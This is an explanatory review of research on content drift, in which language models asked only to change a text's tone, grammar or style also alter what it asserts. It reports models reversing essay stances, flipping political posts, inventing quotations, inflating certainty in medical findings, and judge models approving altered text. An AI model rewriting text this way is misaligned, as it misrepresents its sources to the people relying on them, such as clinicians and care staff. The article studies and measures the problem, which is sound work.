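# Content drift when AI is asked only to change tone or style

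## What does it mean to change only the style of a text?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. More than a billion people use them every week, most often for help with writing, according to Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. Some paste in an email, a report or a page of notes and ask for a warmer, plainer or more formal version. They want only the wording to change, but the model sometimes changes the facts too.

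Register is the tone and manner of a text, such as formal, warm, plain or journalistic. An assertion, or claim, is something a text presents as true that could be false. "The bus leaves at nine" is an assertion, and changing "leaves" to "departs" changes only its register. Content drift is any change in what a text asserts when the request was only to change its style.

Computer scientists were studying this kind of rewriting, under the name text style transfer, well before chatbots became common. *Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes the aim as controlling the style of a text automatically "while preserving the style-independent content". The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of an output text t′ given the source text t and a desired stylistic attribute s, such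 as informality. The output should show the new attribute, keep the content of the source and read as though a person wrote it. Researchers use the term content preservation for the degree to which a rewrite keeps the source's assertions. The survey requires source and output to have similar content, "for some definition of 'similar'". Choosing that definition is the difficult part, because without one nobody can tell whether a rewrite has failed to preserve the content.

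### A test for content drift

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, a study of how well language models detect altered meaning, offers a test: a rewrite has changed the meaning if it rules out a situation that the source permits. Suppose a geology passage puts the water content of a mineral at "roughly 1.5 percent" and an editor changes "roughly" to "exactly". A true value of 1.49 percent fits the source but contradicts the rewrite, so the meaning has changed. The test compares only the two texts, so it works even when the reader can't check the facts, as is often the case when someone reads a file years later.

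The search should also cover situations that the source rules out but the rewrite permits, since these show that the rewrite has lost something. Both searches test for entailment, which holds between two texts when the second must be true if the first is. A rewrite is faithful when the source supports everything it asserts, whether or not the source is true. A faithful rewrite can still be incomplete, because it can leave out part of the source. Someone who asks only for a new tone wants each text to entail the other.

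Consider two sentences from an imaginary care record:

> Mr A sometimes skips lunch. His daughter visits on Sundays.

A faithful rewrite might run as follows:

> Mr A goes without lunch at times. His daughter comes to see him on Sundays.

On any ordinary reading, no situation makes one version true and the other false. Now compare a version that has drifted:

> Mr A often skips lunch. His devoted daughter visits on Sundays. "I don't like to be a bother," he says.

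This version is livelier, but it also changes the content in three ways. "Often" adds a claim, because the source could describe a man who skips lunch twice a month and the rewrite could not. That difference could affect a care manager's decision about whether Mr A needs a meal service. "Devoted" adds a judgment, since the source would also fit a daughter who comes grudgingly or for his bank card. The last sentence is an invented quotation, and readers of a record take quotation marks to mean that somebody heard Mr A say those words. It also suggests a motive for the missed lunches, which the source does not explain.

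Certainty distortion is a change in how sure the text sounds about a claim, such as "may" becoming "does". The change in Mr A's lunches is not an example, because "often" and "sometimes" differ in frequency, not certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give a case from a radiology report. The report mentions chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one of several possible explanations for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 (8B), a small language model, was asked to paraphrase the passage and attributed the space to the disease outright. Even if the patient has the disease, the paraphrase is a distortion, because the radiologist left other diagnoses open and a clinician reading the new version could stop looking for them.

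A stance shift is a change in the position a text takes on a disputed question. Abdulhai and colleagues gave language models student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each essay, and in some cases asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for the cars. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition, that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. This one edit combines a stance shift, a certainty distortion and an added claim, and the student's conclusion no longer follows from the reason given for it.

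Omission means leaving out something stated in the source. If the note on Mr A becomes "His daughter visits", the rewrite leaves out the day. It would be true even if she came only on Wednesdays, which would contradict the source. Omissions are harder to notice than additions, because a reader who has only the rewrite can't tell that anything is missing.

### Where the line is hard to draw

The test depends on people agreeing about what a sentence permits, which they don't always do. Belem and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of texts and asked which text in each pair expressed more certainty. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much ordinary prose is harder to judge than a change from "roughly" to "exactly".

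Some word choices also convey an attitude without affecting whether the sentence is true. The logician Gottlob Frege called this colouring. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, discusses Frege's pair "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night". For Frege, both sentences express the same thought, so one cannot be true while the other is false. The test therefore detects no difference, even though "cur" gives the reader a lower opinion of the dog. Frege also counted "regrettably" and "fortunately" among the words that add something beyond what the sentence asserts.

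Conjunctions can have this effect too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Assertion* explains that "and" and "but" contribute equally to whether a sentence is true or false, but a speaker who uses "but" also indicates a contrast. Philosophers call such a hint an implicature. Suppose a rewrite joins the two sentences about Mr A: "Mr A sometimes skips lunch, but his daughter visits on Sundays." Every fact is still there, but the reader may now infer that the visits make up for the missed lunches, which the original didn't suggest. Even the faithful rewrite is not perfectly neutral, since "skips" hints at a choice and "goes without" hints at a lack.

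"Devoted" raises a different problem, because philosophers distinguish what a speaker asserts from what the speaker presupposes. The usual sign of a presupposition is that it survives when the sentence is negated. "Martha regrets drinking John's home brew" and "Martha doesn't regret drinking John's home brew" both imply that she drank it. Likewise, "His devoted daughter does not visit on Sundays" still treats the daughter as devoted. On a narrow philosophical reading, the drifted rewrite therefore presupposes her devotion without asserting it. That is a poor reason to accept the word in a style-only rewrite, because her devotion could be false and a reader will believe in it as readily from an adjective as from a full sentence. The broader definition of an assertion, as anything a text presents as true that could be false, covers presuppositions too.

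Style is harder to separate from content in plain-language rewriting, because a simpler text usually has to be less detailed. The survey by Troiano and colleagues describes a collection of medical texts in versions for professionals and for the public. Replacing "dyspnea" with "shortness of breath" keeps the meaning, but replacing "About 1/1,000" with "quite small" loses the number, since "quite small" could also describe one in two hundred. In another example, the expert sentence is "Many cause dyspnea, pleuritic chest pain, or both", and the lay version calls shortness of breath and chest pain "the most common symptoms". The lay version thus rules out the possibility, left open by the expert sentence, that another symptom such as a cough is more common. The survey still presents the pair as an example of a change in style.

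A plain version may also need words that the source lacks. If a note records that Mr A has dysphagia, a version for his family might explain that dysphagia means difficulty swallowing. A correct definition passes the test because it rules out nothing that the source allowed. Adding that Mr A has trouble with bread would make a new claim about him, even if it sounded helpful.

*Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) has terms for these cases. Content entanglement means that changing the style adds or removes detail, as in rewriting for a lay audience. Meaning entanglement means that changing the style changes the meaning, though the details can stay the same. The paper's example is sentiment transfer, in which a system turns a negative text into a positive one. Researchers long treated this as a style task, although a restaurant review makes a different claim once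 it praises the soup instead of condemning it.

Such cases raise a more general doubt about whether style and content can be separated at all. *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?* (2018) states the ideal of separation most clearly: "any semantically relevant information could be expressed in any style". Some systems have relied on an even stronger assumption, that each word carries either style or content, but words like "cur" and "devoted" carry both. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) calls style "inseparably woven into spoken and written language", though it notes that researchers remain divided. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review with experiments, supports the doubt by noting that what authors want to communicate can influence the style they choose. For example, a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis writes tentatively, and that tone is both part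 of the note's register and information about the patient.

Troiano and colleagues take the doubt further. They write that the field has no stable definition of style, and that assuming any text can take on any stylistic attribute treats style and content as independent. If changing an attribute always loses content, it cannot be a sensible goal for style transfer. Their survey includes an example from research on reframing news, which treats a story's angle as its style. In the economic version, a spokesman for a bill's sponsors says that it is time for Congress to act. In the legal version, the spokesman says that "illegal aliens" are a growing problem, which is an invented quotation by the test above.

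Someone who keeps records doesn't need a general theory of style to decide which assertions must stay the same. Kaliutau's study includes a short checklist that covers factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and cause. A care team could add who said what, and when. The register can still change a good deal while those points stay fixed. "About 1/1,000" can become "about one in a thousand" in plain prose, and a warm tone doesn't require "sometimes" to become "often". The argument from inseparability shows that no rewrite is perfectly neutral, but most of the changes that would matter to Mr A are avoidable.

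The reply is weaker on attitude. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, into tools that transcribe and summarise social workers' conversations. Social workers had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts in the output. A list of fixed assertions would cover an error like that. Parker also warns that mild but persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder to spot than inaccuracy. If the bias lies in tone and emphasis, a list of assertions could miss it.

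### How language models write, and how other models check them

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far, including the request and the source text. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A rewrite is therefore normally a new text generated from the beginning, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that a word such as "sometimes" will stay when the words around it change.

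A model first learns these probabilities by predicting the next token across a vast amount of text. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at doing what a user asks. Instruction tuning then trains the model to carry out requests, using examples that pair a request with a suitable response, such as "make this email more polite" with a politer email.

Training on human preferences usually comes next. People compare two or more responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model to predict human ratings, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Other methods adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. Either way, the model learns from raters' preferences, and a rater who doesn't check a rewrite line by line against its source can prefer one that has drifted from the source's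 content.

Researchers cannot read thousands of texts to measure drift, so they rely on two main tools. One is the text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Abdulhai and colleagues computed embeddings for essays before and after revision and plotted them as points on a plane, with an arrow from each draft to its revision. A long arrow indicates a large change, but it does not show which sentence changed or whether the change was in tone or fact.

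A model judge is a language model that scores or approves another model's output. Belem and colleagues used one, GPT-5.4-mini, to compare the certainty of a source text and its rewrite. The judge saw them only as Text A and Text B, wrote out its reasoning about each, and then chose a point on a five-step scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Because the order of the texts can affect a judge's choice, the researchers ran each comparison twice, switching the order the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the two answers favored different texts.

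Judges can also make false approvals, which means they accept a rewrite whose meaning has changed. In one of Kaliutau's trials, the altered version of "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected the alteration when it was the only change in the passage. It approved the same altered sentence after another model had reworded everything around it, and its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

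## How much do models change the message when asked only to edit?

Two recent studies of AI editing appear to contradict each other. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that language models alter the meaning of student essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, report that rewritten texts keep their core content, because 87 percent of their similarity scores were above 0.95 (the maximum is 1). The two teams gave different instructions to different models, and neither counted how many claims changed.

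### Student essays revised by three models

Abdulhai and colleagues used ArgRewrite-v2, an existing collection of essays. For that collection, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An expert commented on every draft, and the students then revised their own work. Their second drafts provide a human baseline for models given the same essays and comments.

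The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked each for five things: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar correction, a completion and an expansion. Completing or expanding an essay requires new content, so only the other three tasks test editing. In the main runs, the models also saw the expert's comments.

In a plot of the drafts' embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a part of the plot that held no human-written essays. For general revisions, GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude moved them least.

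To measure changes in vocabulary, the team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts and ignores word order. Let P(w) be the share of the first text that consists of the word w, Q(w) its share of the second text, and M(w) the average of the two. Then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

Texts with identical word shares score 0, and texts with no words in common score 1. In "Mr A sometimes skips lunch", each of the five words has a share of 1/5. If an editor changes "sometimes" to "often", the other four words contribute nothing, because their shares stay the same. "Sometimes" has a share of 1/5 in the source and an average of 1/10 across the two versions, so it contributes ½ × 1/5 × log₂ 2, or 0.1. "Often" contributes the same amount, so the divergence is 0.2. The faithful version, "Mr A goes without lunch at times",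 has only three words in common with the source and scores about 0.5, higher than the edit that changed the meaning.

The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. (These values are best compared with one another, since the scale depends on the logarithm and on whether the software takes a square root.)

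In general revisions, the three models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent, whereas the students typically changed each part of speech by less than 5 percent. Pronouns and adjectives are therefore worth checking for changes in meaning, although these figures don't show that any claim changed. An essay that loses "I" may no longer report the student's own experience, and an added adjective can add a judgment, as "devoted" did in the note about Mr A's daughter.

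The best evidence that models change the message comes from the essays. Besides the grammar edit in which Claude reversed a student's reason, the paper prints a general revision by GPT-5 mini. The student had listed four objections to self-driving cars and granted that both sides made valid points before supporting the cars. The revision reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. It then called "continued investment and deployment the responsible course", although the student's paragraph doesn't mention investment. The researchers write that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

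### Emotional language

Abdulhai and colleagues also counted emotional words, using a standard list that links English words to feelings such as trust and fear. General revisions raised the density of positive words by 37 to 54 percent and of negative words by 24 to 38 percent. The researchers call this a rough doubling in their introduction, which overstates the increase. The students' revisions typically changed each category by less than 5 percent.

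Another study seems to have found the opposite. ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* describes work by Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal in PNAS Nexus. They compared 50,000 tweets about climate change with versions rephrased by several language models. The models moved strongly positive and strongly negative tweets closer to neutral, even when the prompt told them to preserve the sentiment. The same happened with Amazon product reviews.

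Both results can be true. A sentiment score measures the overall balance of a text, so an essay that gains both positive and negative emotional words can still score as more neutral. Word counts also don't measure intensity, because "furious" and "annoyed" each count as one negative word. The texts differed too, and an essay that weighs several arguments has room for more feelings than a tweet.

Softening the sentiment of a text sometimes changes only its register, but it can also remove a claim. If a customer calls a kettle "dangerous junk" and the rewrite says it "fell short of expectations", later readers won't see the safety warning. The researchers found that the effect could also mislead people who study public opinion. Repeating earlier analyses of attitudes to climate change with the rephrased tweets gave notably different results.

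### What the instructions asked for

The large changes that Abdulhai and colleagues report for "minimal" edits can't show that models ignore a request for restraint, because the models weren't given one. The paper describes these edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model can follow that instruction and still reword every sentence. Claude changed more vocabulary under this prompt (an average divergence of 0.570) than in its general revisions.

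The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar," asked for a narrow edit. In some runs, though, the model also received an expert's feedback, which covered the essay's claims, evidence and reasoning as well as its wording. Without the feedback, grammar edits barely changed the essays. On one set of embeddings, the shift was 0.010 for Claude, 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. With the feedback, it was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini.

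Whether the model was asked for a grammar edit or a rewrite mattered even more. On a second set of embeddings, again without feedback, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits produced a shift of 0.051, while its "minimal" rewrites produced a shift of 0.240. For Gemini, the figures were 0.039 and 0.347.

However, the feedback doesn't fully explain the models' changes. The students had the same comments, so it is fair to compare their revisions with the models' general revisions, and the students changed much less. Emotional language also increased more when the models worked without the comments. A small average shift is only partly reassuring, because reversing one reason in a long essay would hardly move its embedding.

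Other work supports the view that models usually make only narrow edits when asked for them. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of whether software can detect AI-written disaster reports, had a language model proofread 3,000 human-written posts, correcting only spelling, grammar and punctuation. The model returned a large proportion of them unchanged.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) examined 273,420 edits that Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b made in response to 31 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to adding detail. The edited texts had slightly more varied vocabulary than their human sources and did not take on the statistical profile of text that AI had written from scratch. The study measured features of style, such as word variety and sentence length, so an edit that changed "may" to "does" would barely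 change any of them.

### Essays written with a model's help

The abstract of the paper by Abdulhai and colleagues reports a nearly 70 percent rise in neutral essays, but that figure comes from a separate experiment in which there was no draft to edit. The researchers asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The researchers classed 28 of those 55 as light users, including 12 who refused to let the model generate any of their essay. The other 27 estimated that the model generated at least 40 percent of their text.

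The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among these heavy users than in the group without AI, according to a model judge. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30 percent would become about 51 percent. The light users' essays resembled those written without AI.

The result is about delegating an essay, so it doesn't measure how often an edit changes a finished text. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but the participants chose how much to rely on it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write. If so, some of their essays would have been neutral even without it.

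### Posts that changed sides

Short posts on disputed subjects are a clearer test because most of them take a position. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The models had a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning", and each request asked for an improved, more engaging or more polished version. LinkedIn offered a similar rewriting feature for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

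The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), using five classifiers built on text embeddings. They counted a flip when the original and the rewrite fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. The table gives the percentage of flips in each direction for six of the nine models. For climate change, "for" means acknowledging the problem.

| Model | Feminism: against to for | Feminism: for to against | Climate change: against to for | Climate change: for to against | Atheism: against to for | Atheism: for to against |
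|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8 | 0.4 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 19.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59.4 | 1.2 | 50.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.7 | 1.1 | 28.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0 | 4.0 | 19.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8 | 0.9 | 14.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study and the most recent, flipped far fewer posts than Gemma 3 12B, but it still moved nearly one in five anti-feminist posts to the other side. It flipped only 2.3 percent of the posts against Clinton and 3.6 percent of those against Trump.

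A second task asked the models to turn a one-sentence argument into a post, on eight topics that again included abortion. This is closer to drafting than to editing, but the models had the same instruction to keep the meaning. Luna reversed the position of 20.8 percent of the arguments against gun control and 0.6 percent of those in favor. On the death penalty, it turned 11.2 percent of supporting arguments into opposing ones and 1.6 percent of opposing arguments into supporting ones.

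In some of the printed examples, the models unmistakably changed the message. One tweet mocked a report about melting ice with the words "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B returned a post saying that "new research shows" Arctic ice thinning, with the hashtag #ClimateAction. It missed the sarcasm, reversed the position and cited research the writer had not mentioned. Llama 3.1 8B removed a hashtag that called abortion murder and added #ProChoice.

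The overall rates are less certain than these examples because they depend on the classifiers' accuracy. The classifiers labeled 86.6 percent of the original tweets correctly, but only 81.6 percent of those about feminism. Tsirtsis and colleagues used only tweets that the classifiers had labeled correctly, but the rewrites had no human labels to check the classifiers against. Random errors would probably make posts appear to shift in both directions, so they don't easily explain a split of 60.8 percent against 0.4 percent.

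A systematic error is harder to rule out. The classifiers were trained on human tweets and might misclassify cheerful, polished prose as support. Gemma 3 12B shifted posts toward both Trump and Clinton, which looks more like a general tendency to add praise than a partisan bias. Human readers could label a sample of the rewrites to settle whether the model added praise or the classifiers mislabeled a pleasant tone.

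The paper's main analysis excludes flips, on the reasoning that few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view, and looks only at posts that stayed on the same side. Gemma 3 12B introduced a bias on every topic in these posts too. Writers are less likely to notice this kind of change, because the post still takes their side and only argues for it more strongly or more weakly.

To see how such changes might add up, the researchers simulated a social network. In the model, person i's opinion at the next step is:

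xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

The first term is the person's starting opinion, weighted by their stubbornness λᵢ. The second is the average of other people's opinions as they appear after editing, where Wᵢⱼ is person j's influence on person i and f is the change the AI makes. The researchers estimated f from Gemma 3 12B's rewrites and ran the opinion model on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, 60 percent of whom always posted edited text. On abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single round of editing. That number depends on people repeatedly absorbing one another's edited opinions, which no one has yet measured on a real platform.

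### How a changed message can score above 0.95

Sourati and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to rewrite texts from seven collections, including essays, Facebook posts, research abstracts and speeches in Congress. Their 12 prompts were typical requests, such as rephrasing a text, making it more formal or polishing it "without changing its meaning". They compared each original with its rewrite by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the study in Nature Human Behaviour, says the scores indicate that the models "largely maintained the original meaning".

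A high similarity score mostly shows that two texts are about the same thing. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and found average similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.84, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. The rewrites still told the same stories, but a version with a false detail would also score far above 0.22. One altered sentence also hardly affects the score of a long text, such as the speeches in the study by Sourati and colleagues, which ran to about 4,000 words per speaker.

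The same shift in meaning can look large or small depending on how researchers report it. For embeddings scaled to a length of one, the distance between two texts is √(2(1 − s)), where s is their cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.95 equals a distance of about 0.32. That falls between the shifts of 0.240 and 0.347 that Abdulhai and colleagues recorded for "minimal" rewrites without feedback and treated as a sign of distortion. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different embedding models and a two-dimensional plot can lose some of the distance.

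van Nuenen did use one of the embedding models from the student-essay study. The similarities he reports correspond to distances of roughly 0.45 to 0.57, and he takes them as confirmation that the rewrites changed form and not content. His own counts give some reason for doubt. The rewritten stories used fewer causal connectives, words like "because", and more abstract language. If a narrator wrote that she left because her brother had lied, a version without the "because" may have dropped her explanation. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the stylistic changes by 32 percent, though they still ran in the same direction.

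Sourati and colleagues had people check a small sample against a loose standard. Four of the authors compared 20 pairs of Reddit stories on a three-point scale, and the average rating was 2.97. The top rating allowed "only" minor differences in information, so a change from "sometimes" to "often" could still receive it.

Their study also gives a hint that rewriting changed more than phrasing. The researchers trained classifiers to guess a politician's party from congressional speeches. After the speeches were rewritten, the classifiers labeled more of them as Democratic, including speeches by Republicans. Word choice alone might explain this, but so might a softened position, and the similarity scores can't distinguish between the two.

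Reading the texts claim by claim would answer the question more directly, and the little evidence of that kind is less reassuring. For his tests of model judges, Kaliutau had Gemma 4 31B reword every sentence but one in passages of up to 262 words, with an instruction to "Retain all factual propositions and qualifications". A review of 24 rewrites found a possible change of meaning in 20, besides the one he had planted. The sample is small, the count includes changes that were only possible, and the prompt required far more rewording than a request to fix the grammar would. The study dates from November 2026, but it used only one mid-sized open model for the rewrites, and none of the studies here tested the most capable models available by then.

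## Do rewrites make claims sound more certain than the original?

Most of the models that researchers have tested tend to make claims sound more certain when rewriting them, although many rewrites also make claims sound less certain. The fullest evidence comes from Belem and colleagues' study of certainty distortion, which included the radiology report in which one possible diagnosis became the stated cause. They had five language models rewrite about 1,200 sentences from science and medicine. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5 and 75.3 percent of the rewrites sounded either more certain or less certain than the source, though many of these shifts were slight.

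### How the distortion rate works

Belem and colleagues begin by imagining a function s that gives any text a certainty score between 0 and 1. If x is the source and x′ is the rewrite, the certainty difference is:

δ(x, x′) = s(x′) − s(x)

If a function could score how certain a text sounds, subtracting the source's score from the rewrite's would give a positive number when the rewrite sounds more certain. Nobody has such a function, and when the researchers asked a small model to score texts one at a time, it often gave identical scores to sentences that differed by a word like "strongly". They therefore had their model judge compare the two texts directly on a five-point scale, from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) through 0 (no clear difference) to +2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

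The distortion rate for N pairs is the share in which the judge finds a difference in either direction:

CD = (pairs with δ > 0 + pairs with δ < 0) / N

Rises in certainty are called inflation and falls are called deflation. Here are five invented pairs from Mr A's care record, with plausible scores:

| Source | Rewrite | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Mr A may have a chest infection. | Mr A has a chest infection. | +2 |
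| The new tablets probably caused his dizziness. | The new tablets very likely caused his dizziness. | +1 |
| He might have missed a dose on Monday. | It is possible that he missed a dose on Monday. | 0 |
| Mr A fell in the kitchen. | Mr A had a fall in the kitchen. | 0 |
| The blood test shows that he is anemic. | The blood test suggests that he is anemic. | −1 |

Three of the five pairs differ, so the distortion rate is 60 percent. Inflation is 40 percent and deflation is 20 percent, a ratio of 2. The distortion rate counts slight and clear shifts equally. If it counted only clear shifts, it would be 20 percent.

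A single score can also miss a hedge that has moved. "Mr A fell, possibly because he was dizzy" and "Mr A possibly fell because he was dizzy" both contain one "possibly", but the first leaves the cause open and the second puts the fall itself in doubt. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes older collections of biomedical text that deal with this by marking each hedge and the part of the sentence it affects.

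### What the models had to rewrite

The science material was 397 single-sentence research findings in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. Each model paraphrased every finding, and then rewrote it in one sentence as a *New York Times* journalist would. The medical material was 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports written at a Boston hospital. The models paraphrased these and also put them into simpler language for patients.

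The researchers chose the X-ray sentences so that an automatic classifier rated half as certain and half as uncertain. Most sentences in a real findings section are plain descriptions, such as "The right lung is clear," so the radiology rates come from a sample with far more hedging than an ordinary report.

### How far to trust the judge

In the study, 129 people each compared 20 pairs of science texts, each with one text by a researcher and one by a model. They often disagreed, even though all of them had passed a screening test by siding with the majority on at least four of five examples. The judge agreed with individual participants about as well as they agreed with one another, and it matched the group's overall view better than a typical participant did. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for an average reader, but its verdict on any one pair is weak evidence. The participants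 saw no radiology sentences, so the medical results are reliable only if the judge works equally well there.

A controlled test gives some idea of how often the judge errs. The researchers had other models change only the certainty of research findings, then gave an early version of the judge 100 pairs with a decrease in certainty and 100 with an increase. It caught 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases. In 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported nine increases and four decreases. Some of those 13 may be real differences, since the researchers often disagreed about such pairs. False alarms this frequent could not produce the science results, but they could explain a good part of the lowest radiology rates.

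An older classifier, trained on people's ratings of scientific sentences, gave lower figures, finding distortion in 25 to 36 percent of the science paraphrases and 3 to 6 percent of the patient versions. These are probably too low, because the classifier hardly registered increases in certainty in the controlled test. Still, by either method, most models inflated claims more often than they deflated them.

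The choice of threshold has a larger effect. When the researchers counted only clear shifts, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent, depending on the model. Four of the five models still inflated certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they deflated it. The highest rates in the study therefore mostly reflect changes that only some readers might notice.

### Results by model and task

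The first four columns of figures give the distortion rate in percent. The last two give the number of rises in certainty for each fall, averaged over the two tasks. (Some of the paper's tables call GPT-5.4 nano "gpt-5-nano".)

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news style | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: patient language | Rises per fall: science | Rises per fall: radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
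| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

On both science and radiology, three of the models made sentences sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. GPT-5.4 nano was about even on science, but on radiology it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it. Llama 3.3 was also about even on science and was the only model that mostly made radiology sentences sound less certain.

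The radiology rates may be lower because the instructions differed, not because models take more care with medical text. The prompt for science paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which forces models to replace even a well-chosen "may". The radiology paraphrase prompt did not. The prompt for patient language required models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, which may explain why most models did best on that task.

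How far a rewrite can raise or lower certainty depends on how certain the source already sounds, so Belem and colleagues used many pairwise comparisons to rank the source sentences by certainty, then looked at the top and bottom quarters. On science, every model except Llama raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the most tentative findings and lowered the certainty of only 10 to 35 percent of the firmest ones. If the models were only drifting toward a middle level of certainty, the two ranges should have been similar. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about 20 percent of the findings that already sounded certain.

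Rates were lower for whole documents. The researchers tested 500 research abstracts and 800 complete findings sections from X-ray reports, this time counting changes per claim in the abstracts and per sentence in the reports. Between 15 and 25 percent of the claims in the abstracts changed in certainty, and inflation was at least three times as common as deflation for every model. In the X-ray reports, 2 to 5 percent of sentences changed. A findings section averages about six sentences, so a 5 percent rate would mean about one altered sentence in every three reports. No independent group of readers has checked the judge on whole documents, and the researchers call these results initial evidence.

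### News style and the human comparison

Asking for news style increased distortion in every model, by 26.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 15.1 for Gemini Flash-Lite, but by only 6.8 for GPT-5.4 nano and 5.3 for Llama. The wording of the rewrites helps explain the gap. In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, but Claude Haiku wrote that "Scientists have discovered" the effect, and Gemini Flash-Lite's wording was almost the same as Claude Haiku's.

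Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty, perhaps because models drop hedges when they shorten a sentence. But even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models raised the certainty of about 45 to 55 percent.

Human journalists strengthen findings too. Each finding in the science collection came with a sentence from a news story. The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9 percent of these sentences, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent of the models' versions.

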